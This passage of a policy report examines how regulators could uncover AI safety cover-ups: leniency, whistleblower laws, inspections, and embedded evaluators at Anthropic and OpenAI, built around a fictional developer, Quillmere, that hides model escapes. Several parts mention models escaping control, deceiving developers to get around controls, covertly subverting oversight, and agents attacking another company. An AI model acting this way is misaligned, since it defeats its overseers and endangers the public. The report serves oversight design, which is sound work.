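Witnesses compelled by the FTC testify to its staff, in private unless the agency orders otherwise. The FTC cannot compel the companies to testify before Congress, although CBS News wrote that it could. Congress calls its own witnesses. In November 2025, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify at a hearing about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had misused its Claude models. Congressional committees sometimes question people privately too. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists interviews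 that one or more committees scheduled for December 1 and 2 with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel about whether buyers had evaded export controls on its chips.

METR's staff could be valuable witnesses because they have tested developers' models and, unlike the developers, have no AI product to sell. The FTC has limited authority to sue nonprofits such as METR, but it can demand evidence from any person or legal entity, so METR could be a witness even if the FTC could never sue it. Developers may show less to evaluators if anything the evaluators see could end up in sworn testimony. This worry is reasonable, though developers' own employees can face the same questions. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking evaluators about particular incidents and developers' public statements rather than everything they saw.

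The investigation is based on consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The law covers a developer that advertises safeguards it does not have. It applies less clearly to a model that only the developer's own staff use, or to an attack on another company, unless the FTC can show that consumers were also harmed.

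The reported demands do not mention compute purchases, investors' rights or agreements between rivals. The FTC asked about partnership agreements and oversight rights in its 2024 study of AI investments, but that study concerned competition. In a consumer protection case, the agency would struggle to justify questions about the side letter or the second training run unless it had reason to think Quillmere had misled customers about them. To investigate the dinner as an agreement between competitors, it would need to rely on competition law and say so in its demand.

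## Whistleblowers and leniency in uncovering secret agreements

A regulator can question Quillmere's chief executive about the dinner only if it knows there is something to ask about. From its own files, it would learn at most that two companies stopped reporting minor escapes at about the same time, which better security could explain. Since the dinner left almost no records, the regulator probably needs someone to come forward.

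Competition authorities use leniency and whistleblower laws to encourage people to report secret agreements. Leniency reduces or cancels penalties for the first participant to report an agreement. Whistleblower laws protect insiders who report wrongdoing, and under some of these laws, they are also paid.

### How leniency works on two companies

The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but few companies used it until the department revised the policy in August 1993. Since then, the first company to confess before an investigation starts escapes criminal charges if it meets the conditions, and so do employees who cooperate. Only one company in each conspiracy can qualify.

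Suppose that hiding incidents is worth $10 million each to Quillmere and its rival. They keep this benefit if the regulator uncovers the understanding later, but lose it if either company reports now. The penalty is $100 million per company, but the first to report pays nothing. If both report on the same day, each has an even chance of being first. If neither reports, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out on its own, so each company can expect to gain $10 million minus 5% of $100 million, or $5 million.

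| Payoffs in $ million (Quillmere, rival) | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Quillmere stays silent | +5, +5 | −100, 0 |
| Quillmere reports | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

If Quillmere is certain that its rival will stay silent, it does better by staying silent too. If it expects the rival to report, reporting as well halves its expected loss. With these numbers, Quillmere should report once it thinks the chance that its rival will report is more than about 9%. Without leniency, a company that reported would pay the full $100 million, so neither company would report.

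With a higher chance of detection, companies have reason to report even if they trust each other to stay silent. If the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out unaided, joint silence costs each company an expected $10 million, and reporting is better whatever the other does. The threshold is 10%, where the expected penalty equals the benefit.

Small penalties can make the scheme fail. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If each company hid five incidents, it would risk at most $5 million to gain $10 million. Quillmere would then stay silent unless it thought its rival was about 80% likely to report.

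Real companies have other reasons to hesitate to apply for leniency. Leniency in one country does not prevent charges in another, and customers can still sue. The Justice Department's programme covers only antitrust crimes such as price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets. An agreement to hide safety incidents may not qualify, so an AI regulator would probably need its own leniency rule covering the penalties for unreported incidents.

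Leniency can uncover agreements that don't involve prices. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Outsiders saw only cars that appeared to meet the legal standard. Daimler told the European Commission about the agreement and avoided a fine of about €727 million. In 2021 the Commission fined the other two a total of €875 million.

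### Evidence that leniency works

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated it indirectly from every indictment and information report (a charge filed without a grand jury) in US cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Miller modelled how cartels form, collapse and get caught to predict how the number of discoveries would change after the 1993 revision. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first as existing cartels come to light. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find.

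The data fitted both predictions. A working-paper version estimated that the detection rate rose and the formation rate fell by roughly 60% each. But these estimates depend on the model, and a later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. The study covers only one policy change in one country.

Later evidence is mixed. Brenner studied EU cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no sign that the EU's first leniency programme, from 1996, had made collusion harder. However, the data mostly predate a major revision of the programme in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, though some studies find that the cartels that do form charge higher prices.

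Companies can also exploit leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) showed that some leniency designs give companies a reason to form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess to those, which makes convictions over their more valuable products less likely. Quillmere might confess to the dinner to draw attention away from its second training run. A regulator should therefore make leniency depend on a full account of everything the company has failed to report.

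Critics also argue that leniency can weaken ordinary enforcement. Officials who spend their time processing confessions have less time to look for cartels themselves, and once companies notice this, they feel less pressure to confess. The problem is a particular concern for a new AI regulator, which would have no record of catching anyone. Whistleblowers can help because companies must then worry that their own staff, as well as their rivals, will report them.

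### What whistleblowers need

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the law had offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI staff don't involve breaking the law.

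A good whistleblower law has to specify who may receive a report. Police, regulators and legislators are the usual choices, because a report to a journalist could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. The law should also protect employees who report inside the company, since many try that first.

Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation but makes follow-up questions harder. The SEC lets people report anonymously and still claim a reward if a lawyer represents them. Anonymity would do little to protect one of three people who heard a story about the dinner, because Quillmere could guess who had talked.

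How well a ban on retaliation works depends on who has to prove what. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and cited alleged misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

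The law should also void contract terms that stop staff from talking to authorities. An SEC rule bans anyone from impeding a report to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges that its employment agreements broke this rule. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also broke it. OpenAI said its policies protected staff's right to make such reports.

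### Rewards in the US securities programme

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. They must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. Someone who speaks up only after the agency has asked about the subject normally gets nothing. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the awards come from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. The report also describes a whistleblower who helped SEC staff understand complicated dealings among many entities but received nothing, because the SEC had collected no money by the time of its final order.

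The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, compared with more than $255 million to 47 the year before. A few large cases account for much of the variation. National Law Review reported that two people shared about $98 million in fiscal 2024.

Rewards also attract weak claims. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent around 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Insiders may also wait for the wrongdoing to grow so that their award grows too. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times that year. It can pay more to people who also used their employer's internal reporting system. That year it also cut four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. People who took part can still receive an award,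 which is useful when only participants know the facts.

Some economists want to extend whistleblower rewards to cartel cases. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first company or manager that provides hard evidence of an undetected cartel. The UK's CMA already pays informants up to £250,000. Since July 2025 the US Justice Department has also offered rewards for reporting antitrust crimes, but only if the crimes affect the Postal Service.

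A reward based on penalties would be small under SB 53. At the SEC's rates, an informant would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum $1 million penalty, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked. A single penalty of that size would also not exceed the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. To offer more, an AI law would need larger penalties or a reward fund that did not depend on them. The SEC could pay a Quillmere insider only if Quillmere had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about its testing.

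### What AI whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An analysis for the California Assembly records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the limits on which staff and subjects the law covers. Other employees can still use an older California law that protects people who report suspected legal violations to the government.

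The broadest text in Congress is Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would bar any employer in commerce from retaliating against current or former employees or independent contractors who report an "AI violation". Whistleblowers who won a case would get their jobs back and double their lost pay. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, dates from May 2025. Its Senate sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

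| | SB 53 (in force) | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Only those who handle the risk of critical incidents | All | All |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators' staff | No | Yes, against their own employer | Unclear unless they work for an AI company |
| Cloud companies' staff | No, unless the company is itself a developer and they handle such risks | Yes, against their own employer | Unclear unless the company counts as an AI company |
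| When a hidden deal is reportable | If it breaches SB 53 or creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | If it breaks federal law related to AI | Also if it amounts to failing to respond to a specific danger |
| Reward | None | None | None |

The draft would stop an evaluator from firing an employee who reported Quillmere, but it probably would not stop Quillmere from cancelling the evaluator's access. An AI law could bar developers from punishing an organisation for its employee's report.

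SB 53 is stronger in some respects. It requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, and it keeps reports about a director or officer from that person. The federal draft has no such channel, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) names California's among the laws at risk.

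Federal protection for whistleblowers has since become less certain. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), lawmakers split the draft into 11 bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, objected that the bill would let anyone report an incident confidentially but contained none of the draft's whistleblower protections. Trahan has since revised the bill.

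Another proposal, a bipartisan bill from October 2026, might reach further. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). It could cover disclosures about cloud companies and chip resellers, but perhaps not about nonprofit evaluators, because the FTC has limited authority over them. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive more clearly protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it covers breaches of competition law.

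### Who could report the dinner

Quillmere's head of safety testing is the most likely source. They may know nothing about the dinner, but they know when the company stopped reporting minor escapes. They can report the unreported incidents to the regulator, which can then ask both companies who changed the policy and why. A whistleblower law can help uncover a secret agreement even if the law doesn't mention such agreements.

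This report could still fail under California's definitions. Under SB 53, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape that did no outside damage might not qualify, so hiding it might not break any rule. The fictional law that applies to Quillmere requires it to report such escapes, so its staff have something definite to report if it hides one.

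The side letter is easier to report under SB 53 if Quillmere's published safety framework promises twelve weeks of testing, because the law penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. If the framework sets no testing period, an employee would have to argue that the letter itself creates a specific and substantial danger. SB 53's main protection would not cover a lawyer in Quillmere's finance team who found the letter, so they would have to rely on the older law.

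Whistleblower protection would also make leniency more effective. If the two chief executives think there is a 15% chance that someone on their staff will talk, the expected penalty in the earlier example exceeds the benefit of silence, and each company should try to report first.

### When an agreement might improve safety

The two chief executives agreed to hide incidents, which helps nobody else. An agreement to slow AI development is harder to judge because it might give researchers time to make models safer, but it would also relieve each company of pressure to improve its products.

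Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. Their complaint focuses on September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several companies about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

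The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and publicly supporting the same idea does not necessarily count as one. If they prove it, though, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. It held that companies cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards, so an agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on when to release them.

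Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies do not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both positions are reasonable because they probably concern different activities. Companies can already publish safety research or slow down on their own, while a joint limit on training is much riskier without legal protection.

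Regulators could instead publish guidance on which safety agreements they consider lawful. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a formal exemption, and it does not give the largest developers a permanent privilege. But private plaintiffs could still sue despite the guidance, or despite a Justice Department promise not to prosecute, and only a law could stop them.

Political approval gives companies little antitrust protection either. AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' informal approval does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a more formal route, giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government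 sponsors for national defence. Officials must supervise these agreements, and participants must keep records that the Attorney General and the FTC can inspect.

### Filing agreements with a regulator

An AI law could require developers to file any agreement with a competitor about testing, release dates, training limits or incident reports. The 2003 statute behind the Plavix case is a useful model because it required both companies to file and to describe unwritten terms. Each filing should state what every participant has agreed not to do, the safety reason for the agreement, and when it ends.

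This would help regulators separate cooperation from collusion. A regulator could check whether a six-month pause came with six months of safety work, and whether the companies had also discussed prices or customers. It could object to one clause of an agreement and leave the rest in place. In the diesel case, the European Commission told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, such as a common design for the filler neck of a fluid tank, but only after years of investigation.

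Filing would not make an agreement lawful or prove that it was honest. From 1962 to 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of their agreements in the hope of an exemption. Officials received large numbers of mostly harmless contracts, while cartels did not file. A regulator should be able to handle the volume of AI agreements, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. It would still need to publish at least a summary of each agreement, since an official who wants AI to slow down or speed up may too readily accept the companies' reasons.

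Quillmere and its rival would not file their understanding about incidents. But the duty to file would make failing to do so a separate offence, which the regulator could prove without showing any effect on competition. The duty would also give the head of safety testing, or anyone else who heard about the dinner, a clear legal violation to report.

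## Inspecting premises and placing examiners inside companies

If Quillmere's head of safety testing reports the hidden incidents, the regulator will know what to look for. But a written demand would warn Quillmere and give it days or weeks to get rid of the evidence. Regulators can avoid this by going to the building themselves. Some arrive unannounced to search for evidence of a suspected violation. Others carry out routine inspections without suspecting anything, and a few keep their own staff inside a company all year.

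| | Surprise search | Routine inspection | Continuous presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | European Commission, in competition cases | US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Federal examiners at the largest US banks |
| Authorisation | A Commission decision, based on serious signs of a violation | An inspection plan or a complaint, plus a warrant if the employer objects | Banking law, with no need for suspicion |
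| Entry | Unannounced, at business premises; homes need a court's approval | Usually unannounced, during working hours | Examiners have desks at the bank |
| Copying | Business records within the subject of the search, including those on phones and servers | Safety records the law requires; a subpoena for most others | Any record of the bank's affairs |
| Questions on site | Staff must explain relevant facts and documents | Private interviews, which staff can decline unless OSHA issues a subpoena | Any officer or employee, under oath if necessary |
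| Refusal | Fines of up to 1% of yearly turnover, and help from the police | The inspector returns with a warrant, and defying it is contempt of court | Orders, fines and possibly the loss of the bank's charter |

### Surprise searches in EU competition cases

The Commission can search a company's offices without a judge's permission. If the company refuses entry, the Commission asks the national authorities for help, which in some countries must first get a court order. The national judge can check that using force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the search is necessary. Only the EU courts can review that, usually long after the search.

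Officials often arrive at several companies on the same morning. They ask the IT department to block certain email accounts, then copy phones and laptops and search the copies with keywords. At night they put seals on the rooms they are using. If they run out of time, they can take copied data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and finish the search there with the company's lawyers present. The Court of Justice approved this practice in 2020, in a case brought by the cable maker Nexans.

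The Commission can fine a company heavily for obstructing an inspection even if it never proves a cartel. The energy company E.ON paid €38 million because someone broke a seal overnight in 2006. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. Messages like these may be the best written evidence of the dinner between the two chief executives, so the Commission would want to get both of their phones on the same morning.

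The courts limit what officials may look for. Before its officials searched Deutsche Bahn in 2011, the Commission told them about a second complaint that the decision ordering the search did not mention. They found documents about that complaint, and the Commission ordered two more searches. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering those two searches. In 2023 it annulled searches of French supermarket groups because the Commission had based its suspicions on interviews that it had failed to record. A regulator that raids Quillmere over the dinner therefore could not use the raid to look for the side letter.

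### When a US inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an OSHA inspector wanted to search the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the business, although nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none because the law did not require one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

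The warrant it required is fairly easy to get. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers or the accident rate in an industry. It does not have to show that the company has probably broken the law. The agency can get the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise. British workplace inspectors need no warrant to enter at a reasonable time, and obstructing them is a crime.

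In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down 5–4 a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court ruled against the ordinance because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. An officer could satisfy the ruling with a simple administrative subpoena, and could guard the register while the hotelier challenged the demand.

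Under the two cases, an AI regulator would need a warrant to walk through a data centre over the owner's objection, and would have to give the operator a chance to contest a demand for its usage logs. While that challenge is pending, the regulator should be able to have a copy of the logs sealed, much as the officer could guard the hotel register, so that nobody can alter the evidence and the review does little harm.

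### Are AI data centres a closely regulated industry?

The warrant requirement has an exception for industries that the government regulates so closely that owners can expect inspectors. The Supreme Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Lower courts have added others, such as commercial trucking. Even in these industries, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion about when, where and what they inspect.

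AI data centres would probably not qualify today. The building, fire and environmental rules that cover them also apply to many other businesses, and general rules like these were not enough in *Patel*. The Supreme Court also asked whether the industry posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare. A regulator could point to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a data centre's lawyer would answer that the danger came from one developer's models and that most of the industry's customers run payrolls and websites.

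Congress could strengthen the case for warrantless inspections by licensing the few sites that train the most advanced models and setting detailed rules for them. A long history of regulation is not essential. When the Supreme Court allowed warrantless mine inspections in 1981, it noted that if a long history were required, even a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant.

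The government would still struggle to show that warrantless inspections are necessary, because a company cannot move tens of thousands of chips within hours. Logs are easier to destroy, but a warrant obtained without the company's knowledge would protect them too. An AI law would probably gain little from relying on the exception and would risk years of litigation over it. It could instead set neutral criteria for choosing sites, such as power capacity, and let judges issue warrants quickly. The Defense Production Act already mentions inspecting premises, but it does not free the Commerce Department from these constitutional limits.

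### What a visit can show about chips

If inspectors with warrants entered the three sites where Quillmere's affiliates keep their 24,000 chips, they could count the racks, identify the chip models and read serial numbers. They could also see whether fast cables connect thousands of servers, a setup that a large training run needs but many other uses don't.

Inspectors don't need to open every server. With eight chips in each, 24,000 chips fill 3,000 servers. If 5% of the servers contain chips that no seller reported, a random sample of 60 servers will almost certainly include at least one:

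Chance of finding one = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

A smaller discrepancy needs a larger sample. If only 1% of the servers are wrong, inspectors must check about 300 to have the same chance of finding one. They must also choose the servers themselves, since Quillmere's staff would otherwise lead them to correct ones. Inspectors still couldn't reach the 16,000 chips rented abroad, although US officials already check some exported chips overseas.

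A visit shows what is installed that day, but Quillmere may have finished its run months earlier. Past electricity meter readings would help show earlier use. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the three sites would draw about 36 megawatts at full load, and ten weeks near that level would show that somebody had used the chips heavily. Inspectors would still need logs, leases and bank records to prove that the chips were training a model and that Quillmere was in charge.

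### Bank examiners

Federal law gives examiners of national banks access to all of a bank's affairs and lets them question its officers under oath. Teams of examiners work on site at the largest banks throughout the year. They read internal reports, attend meetings and compare what managers say with the bank's own data. They report to their agency, which normally keeps their findings secret, and the bank may not publish them either. Agencies usually move a team's head to another bank after about five years to keep that person from growing too close to the people they supervise. A senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

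A bank can give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. An AI law could copy this rule. Quillmere might then show an examiner its lawyer's memo about the side letter, even though it would refuse to give the memo to a court.

Examiners can still miss a great deal. In 2012 about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to *The New York Times*, but none in the investment office whose London traders lost about $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the portfolio out of its standard reports and had not told its supervisor when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in a year. Examiners could also miss Quillmere's side letter if they spent all their time with the engineers and never visited the finance team.

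Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after supervisors had found many of its problems. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first but also strongly criticized supervision. The bank had grown from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion in two years, and supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable this had made it. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff began drafting an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it by then. The review partly blamed a policy shift that had encouraged supervisors to be less assertive and to gather more evidence before acting.

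The case is a warning for AI, because a developer's models can change faster than a bank's balance sheet. An examiner who discovers that Quillmere's investor can cut testing to three weeks achieves little if the agency then takes eight months to send a letter about it. The law should set deadlines for fixing serious problems and specify who can delay a release in the meantime.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

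The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and usually has at least two at each site. NRC rules give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The plant must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors report to an NRC regional office and can normally stay at one plant for up to seven years. Unlike bank examiners' findings, most of their reports are public, apart from those on security.

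The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not understand how serious they were. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer, and the operator had given the agency misleading information. The operator later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

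The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had enough access but drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw. An AI examiner could similarly misread a log of unusual model behaviour, so examiners need specialists to consult and time to follow up small anomalies. The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while a developer can move its work to another data centre overnight. Two inspectors based in Quillmere's main building would also see little of its affiliates.

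### Reviews by a skilled person

A regulator that lacks specialists can make the company pay for an outside expert. Under section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can require a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant, to report on a firm. The regulator sets the review's scope and deadline. It can approve the firm's choice of expert or appoint one itself, and the firm pays in either case. The firm's contract with the expert must let the expert speak directly to the regulator, and the firm's suppliers must give the expert reasonable help.

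Such a review would suit Quillmere well. The regulator could ask an accounting firm to reconcile every chip that Quillmere and its affiliates had bought or rented, and to list every document that changes its investment contract. Accountants do this work routinely, and an AI regulator might otherwise have to hire a permanent team.

Experts may soften their findings because they want more work from the companies they review. In 2015 the consultancy Promontory paid $15 million to settle with New York's financial regulator, which said Promontory had softened reports about the bank Standard Chartered. In the UK system, the regulator controls the scope of the review, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Reviews can also be slow and secret. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and it received the final report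 in 2016. The public saw the full text only in 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it against the FCA's wishes.

### METR inside Anthropic

No law requires AI developers in the United States to accept resident examiners, but two developers have let outside evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the employee-like access Amodei had promised in September. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment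 risk, except for a few categories.

This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written about itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

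Redactions have already kept important evidence from the public. In November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is believable, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and no public authority has the kind of right to see the full version that a bank supervisor would have.

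Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and pointed to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks get rotating teams of examiners. The lack of authority seems the more serious problem, because more staff would help METR see more but would not let it order Anthropic to do anything.

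### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

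OpenAI's terms for Transluce are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. In its favour, Transluce takes no payment, will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

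Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would make the assessors nearly useless to a whistleblower, who would have to reveal themselves to the company first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that nobody has yet set standards for such arrangements.

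Apollo also faces an unusual limit on what it can publish from these conversations. It needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, according to an explanation from Apollo that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also lets the company decide whether an employee's account counts as evidence, whereas a bank examiner can put an employee under oath.

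OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible if the finding is a security hole that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, because customers may be relying on them in the meantime.

### How the agreements compare with an examiner's powers

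| | US bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary pilot | Voluntary pilot |
| Scope | All of the bank's affairs | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal alignment tests | Whether models could subvert control unnoticed |
| Off limits | Very little | Customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI has not approved | Material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
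| Publication | Usually none; the agency gets everything | Yes, without a veto | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Two reports |
| Redaction | The bank has no say over the examiner's report | Categories set in advance, which Anthropic applies | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
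| End of access | The bank cannot end it | No law stops Anthropic from ending it | After six weeks | After four months |

The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners because they can tell the public what they find. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors never saw the 31 warnings the bank received. But an evaluator who discovers a serious problem can only publish it or appeal to the company's executives and board, while a bank supervisor can order the bank to fix it.

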